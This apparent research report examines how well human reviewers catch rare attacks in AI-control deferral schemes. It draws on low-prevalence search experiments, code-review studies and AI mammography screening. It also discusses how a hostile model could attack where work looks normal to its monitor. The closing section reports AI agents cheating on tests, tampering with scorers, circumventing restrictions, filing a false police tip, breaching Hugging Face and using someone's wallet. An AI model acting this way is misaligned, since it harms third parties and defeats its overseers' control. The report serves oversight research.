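A reviewer may miss a flaw because it looks just like sound code, or may have a suspicion and consider it too weak to report. Signal detection theory separates the two cases. Suppose each function gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, and the reviewer reports a flaw when that impression is strong enough. Let $H$ be the share of flawed functions that the reviewer reports and $F$ the share of sound functions that the reviewer reports by mistake. If impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

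$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. The first quantity, $d'$, is called sensitivity and measures how well the reviewer can tell flawed work from sound work. The second, $c$, is called the criterion and measures how much evidence the reviewer demands before reporting a flaw. In these experiments, a false alarm is a report of a target that is not there, so $F$ is the false alarm rate.

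With a criterion of 0, a reviewer with a $d'$ of 2, the same gap as in the running example's suspicion scores, misses 16 percent of flaws and wrongly rejects 16 percent of sound work. With a criterion of 1, the same reviewer misses 50 percent of flaws and wrongly rejects only 2 percent of sound work. If sensitivity stayed the same in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the rise in misses from 7 to 30 percent corresponds to an increase of about 0.95 in the criterion.

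Demanding more evidence when flaws are rare makes sense for someone who wants to minimize errors. With one attack in 780 flagged tasks, the reviewer in the example would make the fewest errors by approving 99 percent of attacks. If the reviewer instead counts a successful attack as a loss of 4,000 tasks and a wrong rejection as a loss of 0.4 of a task, the best policy approves only about 1 percent of attacks but also rejects about 61 percent of honest work. This policy requires the same ability to tell attacks from honest work as the first, but the reviewer must be willing to reject hundreds of functions in every run and be wrong about nearly all of them.

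Rarity also makes people stop looking sooner. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. Students' accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with how long they searched before answering that there was no T.

### What the experiments have in common

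Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined the results of many such experiments. They included peer-reviewed studies in English that compared a low prevalence, between 1 and 30 percent, with a medium one, between 40 and 60 percent. About 140 comparisons otherwise qualified, but fewer than half had enough data to calculate both sensitivity and the criterion, which left 62 comparisons from 29 publications.

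At low prevalence, the criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.46 to 2.14. These standard deviations measure how much participants differ from one another, so the figure does not convert directly into a share of missed targets, but the effect is very large. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 on average, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which is compatible with no difference. People could still tell targets from non-targets about as well, but they were more reluctant to report a target.

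The true average may be somewhat smaller than 1.80, because the smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. This can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. They expect 95 percent of future studies to find a shift between 0.10 and 3.50, so the direction of the shift is much more certain than its size.

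The shift was much larger, by about 0.97 (interval 0.08 to 1.86), when participants learned after every display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect nothing when feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. In experiments with road hazards and with abnormal blood cells, the shift disappeared when participants got no feedback. Summaries after a block of displays had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

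This is moderately good news for deferral, because nobody can tell code reviewers right after they approve a function whether it was sound. Caruso and colleagues believe that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem in workplaces that lack it. But expectations also affect the criterion, and honest operators will tell their reviewers that almost everything in the queue is harmless.

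Hiring experts may not remove the effect. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and transport security officers). *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested specialists at their normal work, without AI. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of an urban hospital, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in that session.

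*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reached a different conclusion. It argued that many misses are slips of the hand by people used to pressing the same button, and found that misses fell when participants could correct their last answer. According to Peltier and Becker, other researchers could not replicate this result, and Mitroff himself later published evidence of the low-prevalence effect. Such slips seem to matter mainly in quick, easy searches, unlike reading code.

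However, people differ a great deal in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study, visual memory, attention, introversion and accuracy at 50 percent prevalence together explained more than half of the variation in accuracy on rare targets. Students who searched well when a T was common tended to search well when it was rare, with a correlation of 0.67. This suggests that reviewers could be chosen using a test with many targets, which takes far less time than one in which targets are realistically rare.

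### Remedies that did not work, or worked at a price

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Filming the participants improved detection in general but left the effect as large as before. Neither showing half of the display at a time nor making people wait before they answered helped. Peltier and Becker also used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at, but this did not improve their search performance (*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*).

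The evidence on whether adding a second reader helps is mixed. If each of two reviewers independently approves 30 percent of attacks, both approve only 9 percent. In one experiment by Wolfe's group, however, two people often missed the same targets. A later experiment by another group found that a second person did help. *Errors in visual search* offers a possible explanation. Its experiments suggest that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look should often catch them. But people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. A flaw that takes special knowledge to recognise is more like the hard-to-see targets, at least if both reviewers have the same training.

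The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. With these instructions, people pick something in every display, including those without a target. When another research group added a second step, in which participants decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. Becker and colleagues consider the method impractical for airports, but the unnecessary picks might be acceptable for deferred code. A reviewer could pick the most suspicious function in each batch of ten, and the trusted party could redo it without anyone deciding whether it was an attack. Redoing 50 functions per run would reduce the company's output by the equivalent of 20 tasks. It is still unknown whether people can rank functions as well as they rank letters.

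Other methods find more targets by making people more willing to report them. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had volunteers without medical training search 500 mammograms, of which 4 percent contained a cancerous mass. They told one group, falsely, that it was missing about 40 percent of cancers while most people missed 20 percent. This group missed fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback, but it also raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not differ significantly. When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose.

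Lying to reviewers would be a poor policy even if it worked better. Honest appeals worked less consistently. A signed pledge to do one's best reduced the effect when people searched for letters, but not when they searched mammograms. Emphasising the medical importance of the task led people to miss fewer cancers. Money can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, although prevalence influenced the search more than reward did.

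### Known targets in the queue

A more direct approach is to make targets less rare. Wolfe's group had people search 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2 percent of which contained a target. They added ten blocks of 40 images in which half the images contained a target, and gave participants feedback during those blocks. Misses on the ordinary images fell to the level normally seen at 50 percent prevalence, but false alarms increased, so sensitivity, the ability to tell images with targets from those without, stayed about the same. Two later studies, with medical laboratory staff and with baggage screeners, found that sensitivity also improved.

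Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether fake targets were a better use of time than a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person searched each image at first, and the time saved went into extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and participants knew why the extra images were there. In the first experiment, participants who saw the extra images searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-reader arrangement. They probably found more targets, but probably also raised more false alarms. A second experiment with more realistic shapes showed the same pattern, without convincing evidence of better sensitivity. Each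 experiment had only about 14 initial searchers, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, but Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

Becker and colleagues got better results by scattering the known targets through the task in what they call probe trials. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. Adding 50 probe trials with feedback improved detection in the ordinary displays about as much as a single block of practice did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the share of targets found rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, again without a significant change in false alarms.

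The benefit depended heavily on what the probes looked like. When students searched for both a T and an O, but the probes only ever contained one of the two, they became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in probes, which may explain this. In another experiment, four-fifths of the probes contained one letter and a fifth contained the other. Detection of the more common probe letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, a change that could have been due to chance.

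Airports in many countries already use something similar. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with this system detected more threats than airports without it, though most performance data are secret. Becker and colleagues also doubt that probes could cover the full variety of threats a screener might meet.

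Operators could insert artificial attacks into the review queue in the same way. Adding about 56 to a queue of 500 deferred functions would raise the prevalence of attacks to 10 percent and add 11 percent to the reviewer's workload. Operators could also use the results to estimate how often the reviewer approves attacks of that kind. If the reviewer approved 17 of the 56, the true rate would probably be between 20 and 43 percent.

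However, the gain is probably modest. Suppose probes reduce the share of deferred attacks that the reviewer approves from 30 to 23 percent, roughly the improvement in the eye-tracking experiment. At a deferral rate of 5 percent, the share of all attacks that succeed would fall from 55 to 51 percent. If the hostile model's flaws don't resemble the probes, that share may not fall at all.

### Programmers who review flawed code

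Two experiments have tested how well programmers find security flaws in a proposed change to a program. In the first, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Participants did not know at first that the researchers were interested in security. The code given to 80 of them allowed SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets outsiders send their own commands to a database. The other 66 saw code that did not check whether a number was within sensible limits. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

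In the second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) gave 150 people a 160-line code change with two flaws. One wrote users' passwords into an error log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. A control group of 33 received no special instructions. The researchers told the other participants to look for security problems, and also gave some of them a checklist. The table compares the control group with the 41 people who got the instruction but no checklist.

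| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% | Warning after the first review |
| Number without limits | 21% | 32% | Warning after the first review |
| Passwords in an error log | 3% | 46% | Instruction at the start |
| Outdated algorithm | 21% | 61% | Instruction at the start |

Asking for a security review made finding a flaw about four and a half times as likely. Across both flaws, the control group found 12 percent and the groups with instructions found 54 percent. The 2022 paper describes this as an eightfold increase in probability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

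Checklists did not measurably improve detection. People with a list of 22 questions found 46 percent of the logged passwords and 57 percent of the outdated algorithms. A list of seven questions, all relevant to this particular change, did not help significantly either. Some participants read the list only after they finished reviewing, and others lacked the knowledge to answer the questions. One looked at the outdated algorithm and judged it a good choice.

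In the 2021 experiment, 60 of the 146 participants (41 percent) never found the vulnerability, even after the researchers told them there was one. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number mistook an ordinary bug, also planted by the researchers, for the vulnerability. Operators should therefore ask reviewers to keep looking after they find a first problem. Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success in either experiment. In the first, participants did better if they thought about security when writing their own code or if they reviewed code often.

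Neither experiment can show how many false alarms came with the extra detections, because every participant received flawed code. People told to look for security problems may well report some that don't exist, as Kunar and colleagues' volunteers reported cancers that weren't there.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied how people review code that they believe an AI wrote. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones from person to person. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness,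 did not change.

The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved detection. Twenty of the 32 participants said they judged both kinds of code by the same standards. Fourteen used the prompt displayed above the AI-labelled code, some as a specification to check the code against. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which people who believed a change came from a machine looked less at the code and more at its tests. That habit would not help catch a flaw that passes the tests.

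### How far pictures can stand in for code

The criterion probably shifts in the same direction when people review code, though perhaps not by the same amount. The shift appears in searches for letters, weapons and tumours, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of image. It affects how people make decisions under uncertainty, and code reviewers also have to decide when a vague suspicion is worth reporting. Braz and colleagues' experiments fit this account. An instruction to look for security problems can change what reviewers expect and consider worth mentioning, even though it can't teach them what SQL injection is.

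The size of the effect is much harder to transfer. In most of the picture experiments, people recognise the target once they look straight at it, but a reviewer can read every line of a flawed function and still not understand what is wrong. Many of Braz and colleagues' participants said they had lacked the necessary knowledge, which does not depend on prevalence. The mechanism behind probe trials may transfer least of all, because it guided people's eyes towards particular shapes, and security flaws have no common shape.

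A direct test would give reviewers the same flawed functions at high and low prevalence, but the low-prevalence condition would take a lot of reviewing time. At ten minutes per function, a test with 30 flaws takes 10 hours at 50 percent prevalence, 500 hours at 1 percent, and 3,900 hours at one flaw in 780 functions.

### When a lower threshold weakens the reviewer

The experiments on code put rough limits on how much a human reviewer would add to deferral. A flag acts as a prompt, so a reviewer opening the first flagged function of the day may resemble the prompted group in Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, which missed 46 percent of the flaws. At a deferral rate of 5 percent, about 66 percent of attacks would then succeed. After hundreds of false alarms, the reviewer may be closer to the control group, which missed 88 percent, in which case about 92 percent of attacks would succeed.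 If the trusted party redid the work instead of reviewing it, 36 percent would succeed.

The earlier calculations treated the reviewer's error rate as fixed, so lowering the threshold always stopped more attacks. If false alarms make reviewers less willing to report a flaw, part of that gain disappears. Suppose a reviewer approves 30 percent of attacks when the operators defer 5 percent of the work. Deferring 20 percent sends the reviewer more attacks, but also four times as many functions, of which only about one in 2,300 is now an attack. The lower threshold still improves safety if the reviewer then approves fewer than 49 percent of attacks. Above that, the operators would get less protection despite 1,500 more reviews per run.

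It is uncertain whether reviewers would get that much worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence, measured in percentage points. By that rule, going from one attack in 780 to one in 2,300 would change almost nothing, because both rates are close to zero and most of the decline in performance would already have happened. But data from the screening game suggest that differences in prevalence still matter below 1 percent. The meta-analysis cannot settle this, because it included no experiments with a prevalence that low.

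Operators could measure this with their own reviewers by inserting artificial attacks at each threshold. They would need about 100 artificial attacks per threshold to distinguish an approval rate of 30 percent from one of 49 percent. Inserting them all in one run would make attacks common enough to keep the reviewer unusually alert, so the measured approval rate would be too low. Inserting five per run among 500 functions keeps the prevalence near 1 percent, but the measurement then takes 20 runs.

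## Score-based referral at scale in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening already uses thresholds on a suspicion score to direct expert attention, and researchers have measured the results in hundreds of thousands of women. Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every few years. About 6 in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Cancer is therefore about 60 times as common as the attack in the running example, but still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to occur. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and the programme recalls her for more tests if they find something suspicious. AI systems can now score the images first, so radiologists can spend less time on those with low scores and look again at those with high scores.

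### A "normal" tag and a second-look alert

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites. Two AI models scored each woman's images from 0 to 1. The developers had tuned one model to miss few cancers and the other to raise few false alarms.

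If the first model's score was low enough, as it was for 56.7 percent of the women, the software tagged the images "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the second model's score was high enough, as it was for 1.5 percent, the software prepared an alert. The radiologist first read the images without help. The alert appeared only if the radiologist judged them unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this order limits automation bias, because the radiologist has to form an opinion before seeing the software's result.

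With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

These rates are statistical estimates, because nobody assigned women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to read each woman's images in the AI software or their usual program. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software.

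Some radiologists read all the images tagged "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest. They did this because the usual program had better tools for examining difficult images, and because cases were easier to discuss when everyone had made notes in the same program. This habit left more of the suspicious images in the control group, so a simple comparison would have made the AI look worse at finding cancer.

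The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated the probability $e$ that a woman's images would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them "normal". They then gave each woman a weight:

$$w_{\text{AI}} = 1-e \qquad w_{\text{control}} = e$$

Suppose two radiologists read 100 sets of images tagged "normal", 90 with the AI software and 10 without. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9. This method, called overlap weighting, gives the most weight to radiologists who often read both with and without the software, and very little to those who almost always made the same choice.

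The finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the weighting. In the raw data, the AI group had more recalls than the control group, at 44.5 per 1,000 women compared with 38.4, and slightly more cancers, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 6.0. A check in which the AI should have made no difference gave a difference of 0.8 percent, which is reassuring, but the interval was wide, from −9.9 to 11.6 percent. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

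### What the alerts found and the "normal" tag missed

The second model's score exceeded the alert threshold for 3,959 women in the AI group. Radiologists had already judged many of these women's images suspicious, so they saw only 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those 204 cancers made up 12 percent of the cancers found in the AI group, and Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed them.

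About one in 11 of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a diagnosis. They rejected the other 1,156, and nobody yet knows how many of the women concerned had cancer. The researchers plan to find out using two to three years of follow-up.

Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 women in the AI group whose images had the "normal" tag, or about one in 7,700. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or one in 4,300. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The tag may have made them less attentive, but the numbers are small enough that chance could plausibly explain the difference, and the groups differed in other ways. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled women with tagged images slightly more often than radiologists in the control group did, which one would not expect if they had simply trusted the tag.

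Radiologists read images tagged "normal" faster than other images. The median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged "normal", 30 seconds for images with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for images that set off an alert. The study could not measure reading times without AI, so it does not show how much time the software saved overall.

### Leaving "normal" images unread

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images. Radiologists would have had 56.7 percent fewer images to read. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15 percent lower.

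This looks like a very good trade between safety and usefulness. In the AI group, the programme would have missed 20 of the 1,679 detected cancers but avoided 1,885 recalls of women in whom doctors found no cancer, or about 94 for each cancer missed. Across both groups, the software had tagged 45 of the 2,881 detected cancers as "normal", a miss rate of 1.6 percent at a deferral rate of 43 percent. The score in the running example would miss 3.4 percent at that deferral rate.

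But the 1.6 percent counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it leaves out any tumour that both the software and the radiologists missed. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as they do now. They might do better, since cancer would be more than twice as common in those images.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of the idea in 31,301 women. An AI system classified low-risk images as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Standard readings took place in parallel, so no woman's images went unread. The AI arrangement reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and found 15.2 percent more cancers, but raised recalls by 14.8 percent. The fall in recalls that Eisemann and colleagues calculated is therefore not a reliable prediction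 for other programmes.

### The randomised trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning its 105,934 women to groups. The AI system scored each woman's images from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the top 1 percent, radiologists were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which trial group's images to read.

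Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with AI support (338 among 53,043 women) than without it (262 among 52,872 women). Recalls were 8 percent higher with AI support, which could be due to chance. The number of readings was 44.2 percent lower, at 61,248 compared with 109,692.

The later results matter most because they show what screening missed. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. A Lancet press release carried by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), calls this a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval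 runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial shows that having one radiologist read most of the images was not much worse than having two, but not that it was better.

Screening caught 80.5 percent of all known cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group. This difference probably overstates the benefit of AI. Two randomly assigned groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm.

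Interval cancers also show how misleading a miss rate based on detected cases can be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, measured how often two versions of an AI system gave their top score of 10 to images from women with cancer. The older version did so for 87.1 percent of cancers found at screening but only 45 percent of interval cancers. If the same shares applied to the 355 cancers in MASAI's control group, a threshold that selected only the top score would miss about 24 percent of them. The running example's invented score also misses 24 percent when operators defer a tenth of the work.

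### Choosing a threshold to fit the workload

In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system alongside routine screening of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area and compared many possible thresholds and arrangements in this one group. When the AI recommended a recall and the radiologists had not, senior readers looked at the images again. They reviewed images from 1,345 women, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

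At a stricter threshold, they would have reviewed 896 women's images and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The lower threshold required 449 more reviews and found one more cancer. One cancer is too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern matches the diminishing returns on the safety–usefulness curve.

The researchers also used the recorded scores to simulate arrangements in which the AI replaced the second reader for some women. They compared 17 arrangements in all. The table shows two of them alongside the results from the other studies.

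| Study and arrangement | Change in reading workload | Change in cancers found | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues: "normal" images unread (calculated) | −56.7% | +16.7% | −15.0% |
| *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*: low-risk images unread | −63.6% | +15.2% | +14.8% |
| Hernström and colleagues: one reader for scores 1 to 9 | −44.2% | +29% | +8% |
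| De Vries and colleagues: AI as second reader when it and the first reader see no need for recall (simulated) | −37% | 0% | −12.2% |
| De Vries and colleagues: the same, plus extra reviews of AI alerts (partly simulated) | up to −31% | +10.4% | −0.8% |

The saving in the last row is 31 percent if one person does each extra review and 19 percent if three people do. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have data on interval cancers, and simulations cannot show how radiologists would have behaved if the AI had really replaced a colleague.

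Reducing the number of readings can save little work overall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of two UK centres, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of readings but increased disputed cases by 53 percent. Because disputes take longer to settle than ordinary readings, the estimated reduction in total reading time was 40 percent. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9 percent of their working time reading screening images. Halving that reading time would save 4.5 percent of their working time, which is less than the extra time needed if the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent.

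Programmes sometimes set the threshold according to how much work their staff can handle. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a Hungarian site that did this before putting its AI system into regular use. The site raised the threshold so that the system flagged 7.4 percent of cases for extra review, down from about 11 percent in trials.

The referral rate at a fixed threshold can also drift from its target. In GEMINI, the AI recommended recall for 14.6 percent of women, compared with 13 percent in an earlier study at the same site with the same threshold. A software update to the X-ray machines may have caused the increase. The vendor had advised recalibrating the system, but the researchers had no time to do it. An update to an untrusted model could similarly shift its scores, and operators would need new test attacks to measure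 how the miss rate had changed.

### What carries over to AI oversight

Operators could adopt PRAIM's order of steps and show reviewers an alert only after they have approved a piece of work. This would probably help reviewers less than it helped radiologists, because the low-prevalence effect would probably be stronger. In PRAIM, one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, while in the running example only one deferred task in 780 is an attack.

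A high score can also trigger a stronger check instead of another look at the same evidence. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were high. Those who had an MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". For deferred code, the stronger check would be to redo the task.

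The miss rates are much harder to transfer to AI oversight, because tumours do not adapt to the threshold as the opponents in audit games do. In PRAIM, the software tagged few of the detected cancers "normal" because most of them do not look normal to it, but a hostile model could choose to attack in work that looks normal to its monitor.

Screening programmes also learn about many of their misses, since tumours grow and doctors eventually diagnose them, but this record is imperfect. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier images of 119 women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in only 31 percent, so in most cases the original readers had not missed a visible cancer.

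Operators who can learn only from test attacks lack even that record. The Norwegian comparison of AI versions shows why this is risky. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but did no better on interval cancers. Without the later diagnoses, the researchers would have seen only the improvement. An update to a suspicion score could likewise catch more of the attacks that testers know how to write without catching any of the real attacks that the old version missed.

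Screening programmes can also accept some misses in exchange for more detections elsewhere. In PRAIM's AI group, leaving tagged images unread would have missed 20 cancers, while the alerts led to the detection of 204. Weighing misses against detections is sensible when each miss harms one patient, but not when a single miss could do irreversible damage.

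## Records of AI agents in use

In 2026, several operators of AI systems published cases in which AI agents had done things nobody authorised, though operators, unlike screening programmes, can't count on learning later what they missed. These records give some idea of how often agents do this, how soon anyone notices and how people supervise them. Most of the cases come from tests and developers' own internal use, so they are only indirect evidence of what agents do for customers.

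### How often agents overstep

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes how often agents cheat on tasks, with results for 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

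The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Operators can evidently reduce this kind of misbehaviour a great deal by choosing a different model. But neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and each counts equally in the average, however often it comes up in real work. If one real task in 100 offered a similar opportunity to cheat, and agents never cheated on the others, the best model would cheat on about one task in 12,500 and the worst on about one in 160.

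A low average can also hide a high rate in one kind of situation. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8 percent.

Results also depend heavily on who writes the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a similar test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest probability of cheating on that test, at 11 percent, and the next model had 39 percent. In Gray Swan's test, at least eight models cheated in no more than 8 percent of runs.

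The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents went outside the exercise and took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet targeting real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

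The overall rate of 8 percent combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had nine such runs out of 43, or 21 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35, and the other five models had none out of a combined 44. Even these rates are hard to interpret, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents used what it had left online.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against harmful hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

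Newer models do not necessarily overstep less. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI simulated every action in that test and again switched off the filters. The later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Developers' routine monitoring produces far lower figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's results for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single responses) and behaving in clearly dishonest ways in fewer than 0.0002 percent. But an agent may need many completions to finish one task. If a task takes 100 completions and the cases are spread evenly, a rate just below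 0.01 percent per completion means that nearly one task in 100 includes a circumvented restriction.

### How long it takes anyone to notice

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, some on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

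Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to a police department statement cited in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The website had marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. The spam filter prevented the harm but did not alert anyone to the agent's behaviour.

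OpenAI's public page of rogue AI incidents listed 19 by mid-October. According to the Romanian news site Financiarul, they date from January to 6 October, and most took place in May or June. That week, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. In one, which OpenAI identified in September, a model used somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet to make a purchase on 26 June. The company rated two of the new cases "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

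OpenAI's best-known incident came to light sooner, but the victim disclosed it first. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Related activity had been under way since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

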